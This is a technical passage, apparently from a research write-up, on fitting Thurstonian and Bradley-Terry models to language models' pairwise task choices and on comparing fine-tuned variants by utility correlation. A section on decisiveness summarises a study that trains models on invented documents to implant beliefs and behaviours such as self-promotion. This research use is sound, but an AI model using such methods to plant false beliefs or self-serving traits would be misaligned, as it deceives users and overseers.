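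These distances also don't always show how much more one option matters than another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates this with people who judge chatbot answers. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and nearly everyone would prefer accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The choice frequencies are almost the same, so a model fitted to them treats the two improvements as about equally large, although the improvement in medical advice matters far more.

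They asked five people how much they would pay for one response over another, for more than 25,000 pairs, and trained one language model on the payments and another on plain choices. The model trained on payments predicted held-out payments with a 56% lower mean squared error, though the comparison favours it because it was trained on what it had to predict. Regardless of that result, a Thurstonian distance measures how reliably a model picks one task over another, not how much more it values that task. A language model might pick a limerick over a slightly worse limerick 99% of the time and over a phishing email 99% of the time, and the fit would place the worse limerick and the email at the same distance below the first limerick.

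### Bradley-Terry and logistic noise

The main alternative to normal noise is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of a choice follows the logistic curve:

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(μ(x) − μ(y))))

Like the Thurstonian model, the Bradley–Terry model adds random noise to each option's utility and assumes that the option with the higher total is chosen. Here the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, and the difference between two such noise terms follows a logistic distribution. The difference in utility between two options is therefore the log-odds of choosing the first, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability of choosing it.

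To compare the two models, we can rescale the logistic noise so that the difference has variance 1, as in the normal case with σ² = ½.

| Share for the preferred task | Gap with normal noise | Gap with logistic noise |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 84% | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 93% | 1.48 | 1.43 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 2.53 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 3.81 |

Bradley-Terry gives smaller gaps for weak preferences and larger ones for strong preferences, but for most pairs the difference is slight. A least-squares fit of Bradley-Terry to the three-task example predicts 84.6%, 69.9% and 92.7%. This fit is a little worse than the normal one, but with 100 answers per pair both are well within sampling error. Given the first two shares, normal noise predicts that A beats C 93.2% of the time, and logistic noise predicts 92.1%. Distinguishing these two predictions would take several thousand answers per pair.

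In Tsukida and Gupta's simulations, Bradley-Terry did slightly better than the Thurstonian model when the true utilities were close together, even though the simulated noise was normal, as the Thurstonian model assumes. They attribute this to Bradley-Terry's smaller estimates of the utility difference for near-even pairs, which partly offset the exaggeration from sampling error.

Bradley-Terry has a fairly good justification when the chooser is a language model, because sampling a token at a temperature of 1 is mathematically the same as adding independent Gumbel noise to each token's score and taking the highest. If the gap between the scores of "A" and "B" equalled the gap in utility, Bradley-Terry would be exactly right for a single fixed question. It would no longer be exact after averaging over both orders of the options or several wordings, because these add another kind of variation.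 Researchers following Mazeika and colleagues have mostly kept to normal noise. In a comparison of fine-tuned variants, the choice of curve matters less than using the same one for both models and being careful with results that depend on a few tasks at the extremes, where the curves differ most.

### Tasks that win or lose every comparison

Suppose the model picks A over B in all ten answers, and A appears in no other pair. The log-likelihood is 10 · ln Φ(d), where d is A's utility minus B's. It is −1.73 when d is 1, −0.23 when d is 2 and −0.01 when d is 3. It keeps rising towards zero without reaching it, so the maximum-likelihood utility of A is infinite. A computer program will still print a finite number, which depends on when the program stopped.

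Tsukida and Gupta write that maximum likelihood avoids the problem of unanimous pairs because the other comparisons constrain the utilities. This is true if the task that won every comparison in a pair lost at least once to another task. In the three-task example, suppose A won all 100 comparisons with C but still lost 16 to B. Least squares would need an infinite quantile, whereas maximum likelihood puts A about 1.8 above C and predicts that A wins 97% of the time. But if a task has won every comparison against every other task, its utility rises without limit, and if it has lost every comparison, its utility falls without limit.

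Tasks that win or lose every comparison will be common when each task has few comparisons. With 15 comparisons, a task that wins nine in ten on average has a 21% chance of winning them all. Choosing opponents of similar utility makes this less likely, but can't rule it out for the very best and worst tasks.

The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption about the utilities that the researcher makes before seeing the data. Tsukida and Gupta suggest treating the utilities as draws from a standard normal distribution, which subtracts half the sum of their squares from the log-likelihood. The maximum is then finite, because the penalty on very large utilities outweighs any gain in likelihood. The penalised function is still concave, so it is easy to maximise.

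The prior then largely determines the utility of an unbeaten task. For the pair with ten wins and no losses, the gap is 1.16 if the prior has a standard deviation of 0.5, 1.76 if it is 1, and 2.30 if it is 2. The gap also grows with the number of questions. With a standard deviation of 1, a hundred wins out of a hundred give a gap of 2.62. If one model answered more questions than another, its unbeaten tasks would have higher utilities even if the underlying preferences were the same.

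Another remedy is to alter the counts. Replacing 10–0 with 9.5–0.5, one of the standard fixes that Tsukida and Gupta describe, gives a gap of 1.64. Adding one win to each side gives 1.38. They note that no single amount is best in general. All these numbers are defensible, so a paper should state which remedy it used and use the same one for both models in a comparison. A useful check is whether the correlation changes when the prior is twice as wide.

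### When a finite fit exists

The same problem can affect a whole group of tasks even if every task in it has both wins and losses. Suppose the model never picks a harmful task over a harmless one. Raising the utilities of all the harmless tasks by the same amount leaves the gaps within each group unchanged and improves every prediction between the groups. This is true however far apart the groups already are, so the estimated distance between them is infinite.

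L therefore has a finite maximum only if, for every way of splitting the tasks into two groups, each group contains a task that has beaten a task in the other at least once. To check this, one can draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison. The condition holds if one can get from any task to any other by following the arrows. Exactly one set of utilities with an average of zero then maximizes L, because ln Φ curves downwards everywhere and so L has no flat top.

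If the researcher never compared the two groups at all, every distance between them fits the data equally well. A prior will again produce an estimate of that distance, but the data won't inform it.

Under this condition, no finite fit exists for a language model that always gives the same answer to each pair and never contradicts itself, because its top task never loses, its top two tasks never lose to the rest, and so on. Any distances between such a model's utilities come from the prior, so measuring distances requires some inconsistency in the answers. For example, with three tasks, ten answers per pair and a standard normal prior, every perfectly consistent model gets the utilities 1.48, 0 and −1.48. The equal spacing doesn't show how strongly the model prefers one task to another.

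When fine-tuned variants are compared, the prior can change the estimated gap between harmless and harmful tasks, and therefore the correlation between models, even if the choices stay the same. Suppose 10% of the tasks are harmful and two models never pick them over harmless ones. Suppose also that within each group, the two models' utilities have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. If the prior puts the group means 3 units apart in both models, the correlation across all tasks is 0.45. If a weaker prior puts them 6 units apart and the spread within the groups stays the same, the correlation is 0.76.

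### A shared sigma or one per task

Mazeika and colleagues estimate a separate noise level σ for each outcome, while *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* uses one for all tasks. The difference matters for a task whose appeal varies much more than that of other tasks, perhaps because its text is ambiguous or because a harmful detail affects the model's choice only some of the time.

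Suppose a task x has utility 1 and a variance of 3.5, while three other tasks have the usual variance of ½. The difference in utility between x and any of the others then has a standard deviation of √(3.5 + ½) = 2, instead of 1. The right-hand column of the table shows the utility someone would infer for x from each of the other tasks alone if they assumed that every task had the usual variance.

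| Opponent's utility | How often x wins | Without the extra noise | Utility of x inferred with equal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 98% | 0 |
| 0 | 69% | 84% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 31% | 16% | 1.5 |

The noisy task loses more often to tasks below it and wins more often against tasks above it. With a shared σ, no single utility can account for all three results, and the estimate for x falls between its true utility and the utilities of the tasks it was compared with. Two models with the same preferences could get different estimates for x just because it was compared with different tasks. Using a separate σ for each task removes this error if there are enough data to estimate each σ.

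Fitting a separate σ for each task makes the utilities harder to estimate. With n tasks and independent noise, there are 2n − 2 unknowns: n utilities and n noises, minus two because the zero and unit are arbitrary. (Thurstone's count was one higher because he also allowed for a correlation.) Three tasks give only three proportions for four unknowns, so the worked example could not support a σ per task. Larger sets have plenty of pairs, but if a task has only 15 comparisons, many combinations of utility and noise would fit its answers about equally well. The log-likelihood is also no longer guaranteed to have a single peak, because a predicted probability levels off at one half as σ grows, and a curve that levels off in this way isn't concave. Two runs of the same fit from different starting points could therefore end at different utilities.

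A separate σ for each task can also absorb effects unrelated to how much the task's appeal varies. When refusals count as half votes, a fit with separate σs could give a frequently refused task a very large σ, whereas a fit with a shared σ would have to move the task's utility towards the middle. The fit with separate σs might be closer to the truth, but the task's σ would then mainly reflect refusals.

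With about 15 comparisons per task, a shared σ is probably the safer default. With hundreds, it makes sense to fit both versions and check whether the ranking of the two variants' similarities changes.

### Choice noise and the error of the estimate

In a Thurstonian fit, σ describes how much a task's appeal varies from one choice to the next, not the uncertainty of an estimate, which the symbol often stands for. Asking more questions doesn't reduce it, just as weighing more people doesn't make their weights more alike.

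The standard error of an estimated utility does shrink as the answers accumulate. For a single pair with choice probability p, n independent answers and σ² = ½, the standard error of the estimated gap d is approximately:

√( p(1 − p)/n ) / φ(d)

When p is 84%, the standard error falls from 0.15 after 100 answers to 0.015 after 10,000, but the choice noise in each task stays at √½, or about 0.71.

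The distinction between choice noise and uncertainty about a utility estimate affects which tasks a researcher trusts. When Gilg and colleagues listed each persona's favourite and least favourite tasks, they kept only those whose "posterior σ" was below the persona's median, and described them as the better-measured half. The word "posterior" suggests uncertainty about the estimate, and the filter makes sense if σ measures that. If σ measures choice noise, the filter would discard tasks about which the model is truly inconsistent, even if thousands of answers had fixed their utilities precisely. It could also keep a task that the model had seen only three times and picked every time, since very little noise is needed to fit a perfect record.

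## Selecting pairs and checking that the fit can be trusted

The error in a task's estimated utility depends on how many comparisons the task takes part in and how evenly matched its opponents are. As the number of tasks grows, there are soon too many pairs to ask about them all. The 6,000 tasks that Gilg and colleagues used form 17,997,000 pairs. For a larger pool of 10,000 tasks, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports about 15 comparisons per task. At that rate, 6,000 tasks need only 45,000 comparisons, since each comparison involves two tasks. That covers about one pair in 400, so the choice of pairs matters.

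### Why close pairs teach more

If a model picks writing a story over writing a phishing email 99.9% of the time, asking it again adds little information about the difference in utility between the two tasks. It will almost certainly pick the story, and it would do so even if the difference were a little smaller or larger.

Fisher information measures how much one choice narrows it down on average. It is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood, the same slope that a computer follows when it fits the utilities. With σ² = ½, so that the choice probability is Φ(d), a single choice between tasks with a utility gap of d has the information:

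I(d) = φ(d)² / [ Φ(d)(1 − Φ(d)) ]

| Utility gap d | Share for the preferred task | Information per choice | Choices needed for a standard error of 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.64 | 15 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.44 | 22 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.13 | 73 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.015 | 655 |

Information from independent choices adds up, and the standard error of a task's estimated utility is one divided by the square root of the total. Fifteen choices against equally attractive tasks give 15 × 0.64 = 9.6, so the standard error is 1/√9.6, or about 0.32. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.46. Two equally attractive tasks could easily come out 0.46 apart, which would wrongly predict that the model picks one of them 68% of the time.

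This calculation treats the opponents' utilities as known. Errors in those utilities largely average out over 15 different opponents, and if the pairs are well mixed, including these errors raises the standard error only to about 0.34.

Choosing pairs with close utilities can save more comparisons when the utilities are more spread out. If the utilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a random pair gives 0.40 units of information on average, and a pair with equal utilities gives as much information as 1.6 random pairs. With a standard deviation of 2, the average falls to 0.24, and a pair with equal utilities gives as much information as 2.7 random pairs.

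### Adaptive sampling

A researcher can't know which pairs are close before measuring the utilities. Adaptive sampling gets around this by choosing the next pairs from the utilities estimated so far. The procedure that Mazeika and colleagues use has five steps:

1. Ask about a random set of pairs in which every task has the same number of opponents, and fit a Thurstonian model to the answers.
2. For every pair not yet asked about, calculate the gap between the two estimated utilities, and add up how many comparisons the two tasks have had so far.
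3. Keep the pairs that are in the lowest P percent for the gap and also in the lowest Q percent for the number of comparisons. If too few pairs qualify, relax both limits.
4. Draw a batch at random from the pairs that remain, make up any shortfall with other random pairs, put the batch to the model, and refit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.

The limits can be fairly loose. If each one keeps 10% of 18 million pairs and the two are unrelated, about 180,000 pairs pass both. The limit on the number of comparisons stops the procedure from asking most of its questions about the middle of the scale, where every task has many close neighbours.

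Mazeika and colleagues report that this is more accurate than random sampling for the same number of questions. The ratios of 1.6 and 2.7 are rough upper limits on the gain in information, and a real run will gain less because the early estimates are poor. For example, if the true utilities have a standard deviation of 1 and each task has had five random comparisons, two tasks with identical estimates will often have true utilities 0.8 apart. A choice between them then has an information of 0.50, compared with 0.64 if their utilities were equal.

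Using only close pairs would also be a mistake. Suppose 101 tasks are arranged in order and each is compared only with its immediate neighbours, at about 15 comparisons per task. The estimated gap between two neighbours then has a standard error of 0.46. The distance from the bottom task to the top one is the sum of 100 such gaps, so its standard error is 4.6. If the tasks span 3 units, choosing opponents at random would reduce that to roughly 0.7, even though most of the individual choices are less informative. The random first round therefore both starts the procedure and supplies the long-range comparisons that keep this error down.

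Mazeika and colleagues also describe an optional last step. For pairs that the language model never answered, the researcher takes the fitted model's sufficiently confident predictions, adds them as if they were answers, and refits. This adds no evidence about the language model, so it seems best to skip this step when comparing variants. If it is used, the artificial answers shouldn't count towards any of the checks below.

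### Asking about every pair

With a small task set, a researcher can compare every pair instead of selecting some. Autenrieth's study of GPT-5.1 used ten questions for each pair of 144 teaching scenarios, or 102,960 in total. That is more than twice the 45,000 comparisons needed for each of 6,000 tasks to appear in 15, but each scenario appears in 1,430 answers. If the utilities have a standard deviation of 1, their standard errors would be about 0.04.

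A complete design also allows a direct check of consistency, because all 487,344 triples of scenarios have an answer for each of their three pairs. With 6,000 tasks and 15 random opponents each, only about 460 of the 36 billion triples would have all three answers. But 144 scenarios on one subject can't reveal side effects on other subjects. For most comparisons of fine-tuned variants, a broad task set with moderate errors is probably more useful than a narrow one with tiny errors.

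### The same pairs or separate pairs

A researcher comparing a starting model with a variant can choose pairs adaptively for each model or use one list for both. With separate lists, each model gets pairs of tasks that are close in utility for that model. Reusing the starting model's list can give poor estimates for the tasks whose utilities changed most. Suppose fine-tuning moved the phishing email from the bottom of the scale to the top. The starting model's list would mostly pair the email with other harmful tasks. If those stayed at the bottom, the variant would pick the email nearly every time, and the researcher would learn only that it now ranks somewhere above them. Its estimated utility would then depend heavily on the prior.

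If both models are given the same list of pairs, the researcher can compare their choices pair by pair, without fitting anything, and see whether an apparent difference comes from the data or from the fit.

Using the same list of pairs for both models can raise their correlation if some pairs have quirks that the Thurstonian model can't represent. For example, two recipes might invite a direct comparison that a recipe and a proof don't. If both models share such a quirk, it shifts their utility vectors the same way. This effect is small when each task is compared with many others. Suppose the quirks shift the utility gap in each pair by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, identical in both models. Averaged over 15 opponents, they add a variance of 0.25/15, or about 0.017, to each vector. If the true utilities have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated between the models, the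 quirks produce a correlation of only about 0.016. The effect would be larger if each task were compared repeatedly with only three opponents.

A sensible compromise is to choose pairs adaptively for each model, ask both models about every pair on both lists, and add some random pairs that are left out of the fit. This roughly doubles the number of questions, but no task depends only on pairs suited to the other model.

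### Held-out accuracy

The most direct check of a fit is whether the utilities predict choices on random pairs that were left out of it. Zhou and Ackerman used a set of utilities only if its accuracy on held-out pairs was at least 0.85. All 28 of their fits, one for each combination of seven models and four subjects, passed. Their accuracy averaged 0.944 and ranged from 0.889 to 1.000.

It would be a mistake to apply 0.85 everywhere, because the best possible accuracy depends on the model's decisiveness. Even someone who knew the exact probability P for a pair could only guess the likelier answer, and would be right with probability ½ + ½|2P − 1|. The average of |2P − 1| is decisiveness, so for single sampled answers on random pairs:

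highest possible accuracy = (1 + decisiveness)/2

Decisiveness here runs from 0 to 1. If a model's decisiveness is 0.65, even the best utilities can't predict more than about 83% of its single answers, and at 0.33 they can't predict more than 67%. Mazeika and colleagues avoid much of this limit by predicting which option the model picks more often over repeated answers, where accuracy can be higher. An accuracy of 0.80 on single answers could therefore reflect a better fit than 0.90 on majority choices.

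If a researcher holds out some of the pairs that adaptive sampling selected, most of them will be close in utility. At a gap of 0.25, the likelier answer comes up only 60% of the time, so even a perfect fit would look poor. Test pairs must also be left out of the fit in both orders. If the answers with task x first go into the fit and those with task y first go into the test, the test partly repeats the training data.

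Accuracy mostly tests whether the fit puts the tasks in the right order. To check the gaps between their utilities as well, the researcher can group the held-out pairs by predicted probability. When the fit gives one task about a 70% chance of being chosen, the model should choose it about 70% of the time. If the model chooses it 90% of the time, the fitted gaps in that range are too small, even though accuracy on those pairs is high.

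High accuracy can also come from a simple pattern. In three of Zhou and Ackerman's subjects (religions, animals and countries), the options describe a number of lives saved. A model that always saved the larger number would be easy to predict, regardless of how it valued the religion, species or country. Accuracy was highest for religions, at 0.986, and lowest for political policies, which have no such number, at 0.921. But it was only 0.937 for animals and 0.934 for countries, so the number of lives can't fully explain the differences in accuracy.

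### Preference cycles

Looking for cycles doesn't require a fit. Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles became rarer as models became more capable. Their figure of under 1% comes from the largest models of early 2025 and from short descriptions of outcomes, so it may not carry over to long task prompts.

The rate also depends on how many answers lie behind each preference. In the earlier three-task example, the model picks A over B 84% of the time, B over C 69% and A over C 93%. These preferences are transitive. But if the researcher asks about each pair once, the three answers form a cycle with this probability:

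0.84 × 0.69 × 0.07 + 0.16 × 0.31 × 0.93 = 0.087

Ordinary choice noise would make almost 9% of such triples look irrational. Asking about each pair many times and taking the majority choice would remove nearly all of these cycles.

Fine-tuning can raise a model's rate of cycles without making any average preference intransitive. Suppose the utilities follow a normal distribution. If a model's decisiveness is 65, single answers would produce cycles in about 7% of random triples. If fine-tuning then shrinks every utility gap by the same factor until decisiveness is 33, the rate rises to about 19%, close to the 25% that coin flips give. The ranking of the tasks is the same in both cases. Testing whether the average preferences have become circular therefore requires repeated answers for all three pairs in a triple. An adaptive design rarely provides them, so they have to come from a separate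 batch of questions.

A low rate of cycles rules out large-scale circularity but doesn't measure the errors in the individual utilities. Many triples contain tasks whose utilities are so far apart that a cycle is very unlikely. A model could therefore have a rate below 1% even if its choices among fifty similar recipes were close to random.

### Decisiveness and the grafting study

Nutter and colleagues use decisiveness to detect damage from fine-tuning. They study a technique in which researchers invent many documents, such as news articles and company reports, and train a model on them so that it comes to treat their content as true. People usually apply this to a finished chat model because it takes little compute. Nutter and colleagues propose grafting instead, in which they train a LoRA adapter on the model as it was before any chat training and add the resulting weight change to the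 finished model.

They tested both methods by training models towards four unusual behaviours, such as promoting themselves or favouring animal welfare. The figures for Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B are averages over the four behaviours, while those for DeepSeek-V4-Flash come from a single training run on animal welfare.

| Model | Decisiveness before training | After training the finished model | After grafting |
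|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |

Grafting preserved more decisiveness than direct training in all three models, avoiding about 35%, 73% and 61% of the loss. The comparison is harder to interpret for Llama, because the grafted versions also showed the intended behaviour much less. On a scale from 0 to 100, the behaviour scored 27.2 before training, 74.6 after direct training and 42.5 after grafting. Some of the preserved decisiveness may therefore reflect a weaker intervention. However, the grafted models showed at least as much belief in the invented companies and people as the directly trained ones, so the documents had clearly affected them.

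The size of the drop is easier to judge as a change in the spread of the utilities. If they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and σ² = ½, then:

decisiveness = (2/π) · arctan(s√2)

For Qwen3-14B, 65.3 corresponds to an s of 1.17 and 33.4 to an s of 0.41. The directly trained model's utilities were therefore about 2.9 times closer together relative to the choice noise.

With 15 close comparisons per task, the standard error is about 0.32 for both models. Its square makes up 7% of the variance in the starting model's estimated utilities but 38% in the variant's. The variant would need about eight times as many comparisons to reach the same relative precision. With equal numbers of comparisons, the variant's estimates are much noisier relative to their spread, which would make the models look further apart even if they ranked the tasks identically. A researcher can set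 the number of comparisons for each model by first estimating its decisiveness in a short pilot.

#### What decisiveness can't detect

Decisiveness measures only how strong a model's preferences are, not which tasks the model prefers. For example, a variant that reversed every preference of its starting model would have the same decisiveness but a utility correlation of −1 with that model. Decisiveness may also drop because position bias has grown stronger, since position bias looks like indifference once the researcher averages over both orders.

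Estimation error also raises measured decisiveness, because random errors spread the fitted utilities apart. A model that flips a coin for every choice has a true decisiveness of zero, but with 15 comparisons per task, a standard error of 0.32 and no prior, the formula above gives its fitted utilities a decisiveness of about 27. A prior would lower this figure by an amount that depends on the prior's width. Decisiveness scores are comparable only if the number of comparisons and the fitting method are the same, and it helps to fit simulated coin flips in the same way to see what score random choices get.

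### Repeating the whole measurement

The most useful check before correlating two models' utilities is to estimate the same model's utilities again from scratch. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports three repeat runs on Gemma-3-27B with different random seeds, whose utilities correlated at 0.94 with the original run's. If the runs are equally noisy and their errors are independent, this correlation is the reliability, so about 6% of the variance in each run's utilities is estimation error.

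The figure agrees reasonably well with the theory. A standard error of 0.32 would give a reliability of 0.94 if the true utilities had a standard deviation of about 1.3, which is plausible for a pool that mixes fiction and mathematics with requests for help with crimes.

A pool this varied also overstates reliability for many narrower questions. Suppose three quarters of the true variance comes from differences between topics. Within a single topic, the error variance stays the same but only a quarter of the true variance remains, so the reliability falls from 0.94 to about 0.80. Someone who wants to know whether fine-tuning changed a model's preferences among coding tasks needs a repeat run that is reliable for coding tasks.

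The starting model's reliability can't be assumed for the variant either, because a less decisive variant has lower reliability at the same budget, and one that often refuses may give fewer usable answers. Both models need at least one repeat run, ideally with new pairs, task orders and samples. If the second run reuses the first run's pairs and orders, any error they cause appears in both runs and inflates the measured reliability.

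Repeat runs with the same template can't reveal errors caused by its wording. If a model avoids long prompts because the template includes an instruction to complete the task immediately, it will avoid them in every run, and the correlation between runs will still be high.

### Changing the prompt or the opponents

To find errors of this kind, the researcher has to change something that shouldn't matter. Gilg and colleagues did this by adding "You are a helpful assistant". Their correlation was 0.975, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.967 to 0.981 because they used only 200 tasks.

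The changed prompt gave a higher correlation than the repeat runs, which kept the wording the same. The two figures come from different task pools, and the 200-task measurement was presumably more precise. Because even repeat runs correlate imperfectly, 1 − r can't be read as the effect of the prompt. Some or all of the 0.025 shortfall from a perfect correlation may be estimation error, and separating that error from the prompt's effect would require a repeat run on the same 200 tasks with the same prompt.

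The check is also mild. The added sentence describes what Gemma does by default, so a large change in preferences would have been surprising. The check doesn't test the instruction to choose a task and complete it, which was the same in both conditions. Mazeika and colleagues' broader rewording tests are harder to pass, but they cover only stated preferences. A fine-tuned variant may be more sensitive to wording than its starting model, especially if its training data had a distinctive format, so it makes sense to repeat the test on the variant.

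Gilg and colleagues also varied which opponents each task was compared with. They removed one of the five source collections at a time, discarded every comparison that involved its tasks, and refitted the utilities of the remaining tasks. Removing BailBench, the smallest collection, gave utilities that correlated with the original ones at 0.990. For the three largest collections, each about a quarter of the pool, the correlations were 0.945 (WildChat), 0.935 (MATH) and 0.931 (Alpaca).

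These values are high, but lower than the loss of data alone would lead us to expect, since the old and new fits share most of their answers. If the reliability is 0.94, dropping a random quarter of the comparisons should leave a correlation of about 0.99, and dropping half should leave about 0.97. So a task's estimated utility probably depends partly on which other tasks it is compared with. This would happen if a single number per task doesn't fully describe Gemma's choices, or if a missing collection had linked parts of the scale that otherwise share few comparisons. Two models measured on different pools could therefore get somewhat different utilities even for shared tasks.

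### Crude rules

Like the sorting program mentioned earlier, a model that always chose the shorter task would never produce a cycle. It would also pass the other checks. Its held-out accuracy would be perfect, its decisiveness would be close to the maximum, and its utilities would be nearly the same in a repeat run or with a slightly different prompt.

Gilg and colleagues found something similar when they gave Gemma different personas. They told the slacker persona to pick whatever takes the least effort and the contrarian to pick what others wouldn't. They trained a separate predictor for each persona to estimate its utilities from Gemma's internal activity. The slacker's utilities were the easiest to predict and the contrarian's were the hardest. So predictable choices may come from either a simple rule or a rich set of values.

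To check whether a model is choosing by a crude rule, a researcher can correlate its utilities with simple properties of the tasks, such as their length in words, whether they contain numbers, or how long the expected answer is. Pairs that set such a property against the content are also useful, for example a long version of a task the model usually picks and a short version of one it usually avoids. If task length explains most of the variance in the utilities of both the starting model and its fine-tuned variant, a high correlation between the two sets of utilities may show only that fine-tuning preserved a preference for short tasks.

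## Using correlation as a distance between models

Once both models have passed these checks, the researcher has a list of utilities for each and wants a single number for how far apart the lists are. The average task-by-task difference doesn't work because the zero and unit of utilities are arbitrary. For example, fitting the same answers with σ = 1 instead of σ² = ½ makes every utility √2 times as large, so the two fits differ on nearly every task even though they describe the same choices by the same model.

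### Why correlation suits utilities

The Pearson correlation r between those two lists is 1. Replacing every utility x in one list with ax + b, where a is positive, changes the average from x̄ to ax̄ + b, so each deviation from the average becomes a(x − x̄). This multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of r by a, so r doesn't change. A negative a would reverse every preference and correctly turn r into −r.

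*Machine individuality* (2026) relies on the same property to compare language models' ratings of words with published human ratings. The models rated valence (roughly, how pleasant a word is) from −3 to 3 and the human ratings run from 0 to 1, but the correlation can be computed without converting either scale.

A researcher could instead fix the unit by convention and then subtract the utilities. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) fixes the unit for a logistic choice model by setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. When comparing two language models, this makes every utility depend on the two most extreme tasks. Those tasks were often chosen in every comparison or in none, so their utilities come largely from the prior. The correlation uses the average and standard deviation of all the tasks' utilities, which are more stable.

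Invariance to scale is a weaker reason to use correlation when both fits use the same fixed σ. The two lists of utilities are then in the same unit, the choice noise, so correlation removes a real difference in behaviour when it removes the difference in their spread.

### When cosine similarity gives the same answer

With sₓ and s_y for the standard deviations of the two lists, the cosine similarity is:

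cos = (r·sₓ·s_y + x̄ȳ) / √[ (sₓ² + x̄²)(s_y² + ȳ²) ]

If both lists average zero, the cosine equals r. If only one does, the cosine has the same sign as r but is closer to zero, which is why variant Q in the first section had a cosine of 0.20 and a correlation of 0.24. If neither does, the product x̄ȳ can dominate the other terms.

Zhou and Ackerman centre each list of utilities on zero, so the two measures would agree on them. A fit with a normal prior centred on zero does this without an extra step, because shifting all the utilities by the same amount doesn't change the likelihood, and the prior's penalty is smallest when the utilities average zero.

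Mazeika and colleagues used cosine similarity for one of their main results, that more capable models have more similar utilities. Their paper doesn't specify whether they centred or rescaled the utilities first. When they compare different wordings of the question, they describe similar-looking grids as Pearson correlations, so cosine similarity and Pearson correlation may well coincide in their data. For each outcome, they also calculated the standard deviation of the utilities across each model and its four nearest neighbours in accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The standard deviation fell as accuracy rose. Unlike cosine similarity, it depends on the unit of utility, so it supports the main result only if the fits put all the models on a comparable scale.

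Centring utilities over the full list of tasks doesn't centre them within a subset. Suppose a researcher compares two models on only the coding tasks, whose utilities have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in both models. If the models' preferences among these tasks are unrelated, r is 0 but the cosine is 4/5. The cosine is high because both models like coding, even though they don't agree on which coding tasks they prefer. Pearson r avoids this problem because it subtracts each model's mean over the tasks being compared.

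### Spearman and Kendall

The Spearman coefficient is the Pearson correlation between the two models' rankings of the tasks. Kendall's τ is the share of task pairs that both models put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Neither coefficient depends on how far apart the utilities are.

This is an advantage at the ends of the scale, where the prior determines how extreme the estimated utility is for a task that is always or never chosen. In this invented example, both models always reject the phishing email, and a wider prior moves its estimated utility from −2 to −4.

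| Task | Starting model | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | 1 | 0 |
| Write a limerick | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Summarise a contract | 0 | 1 |
| Plan a dinner | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Write a phishing email | −2 or −4 | −2 or −4 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.62 with the email's utility at −2 and 0.87 with it at −4, although neither model's choices have changed. The Spearman and Kendall correlations are both 0.20 in either case, which seems to better describe two models that agree about the email and mostly disagree about the rest.

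Using ranks doesn't completely remove the prior's influence. Among several unbeaten tasks, the one with the most comparisons gets the highest utility, so their order can still depend on the design. Small errors can also distort ranks in the middle of the scale. If two hundred tasks there have almost the same utility, a task may move a hundred places without any meaningful change in preference, while Pearson r would barely change.

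*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting word ratings from language models, recommends calculating both Pearson and Spearman correlations. If Pearson is higher, the agreement comes largely from items at the ends of the scale, as in the example above. If Spearman is higher, the agreement is mostly in the middle and some extreme items deviate. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports both for seven models that scored the same texts, with Pearson in one half of each correlation grid and Spearman in the other.

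Spearman is also the better choice when theory predicts an order but not a linear relationship. Zhou and Ackerman used it to check that a model's utility rises with the number of lives saved in a given religion, species or country. Mazeika and colleagues found that such utilities often follow the logarithm of the number, so even a perfectly consistent model could have a Pearson correlation below 1. Zhou and Ackerman's Spearman coefficients averaged 0.9998, and the lowest average for any model and subject was 0.9979.

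Pearson r is a sensible main figure for comparing fine-tuned variants because it uses the spacing between utilities that the Thurstonian fit estimates. Reporting Spearman as well provides a check on the influence of extreme utilities. Kendall's τ is typically lower than both on the same data, so it isn't comparable with a Pearson figure from another paper. For jointly normal utilities with r = 0.9, Spearman is 0.89 and Kendall is 0.71.

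### What a correlation means for choices

Kendall's τ translates directly into choices. If no utilities tie, the share of pairs that both models rank the same way is (1 + τ)/2. Pearson r has a similar translation if the two models' utilities are jointly normal, meaning that a plot of one list against the other forms an elliptical cloud:

share of pairs ranked alike = ½ + arcsin(r)/π

To derive it, we rescale both lists to a standard deviation of 1 and pick two tasks at random. Let D₁ be the difference between their utilities in the first model and D₂ the difference in the second. The models rank the two tasks in the same order if D₁ and D₂ have the same sign. Under joint normality, D₂ = rD₁ + √(1 − r²)·Z, where Z is independent of D₁ and has the same standard deviation.

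If we plot D₁ horizontally and Z vertically, the cloud of points is round, so the probability of landing in any wedge from the origin is the wedge's angle divided by 2π. The first model's ranking flips at the vertical line D₁ = 0, and the second model's flips at the line D₂ = 0, which makes an angle of arccos(r) with the first. The models disagree in the two wedges of angle arccos(r) between these lines, which together take up arccos(r)/π of the circle. They therefore agree with probability 1 − arccos(r)/π, which equals ½ + arcsin(r)/π.

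| r | Angle | Pairs ranked alike | Matching single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 67% | 61% |
| 0.7 | 46° | 75% | 65% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 86% | 70% |
| 0.98 | 11° | 94% | 73% |
| 1 | 0° | 100% | 73% |

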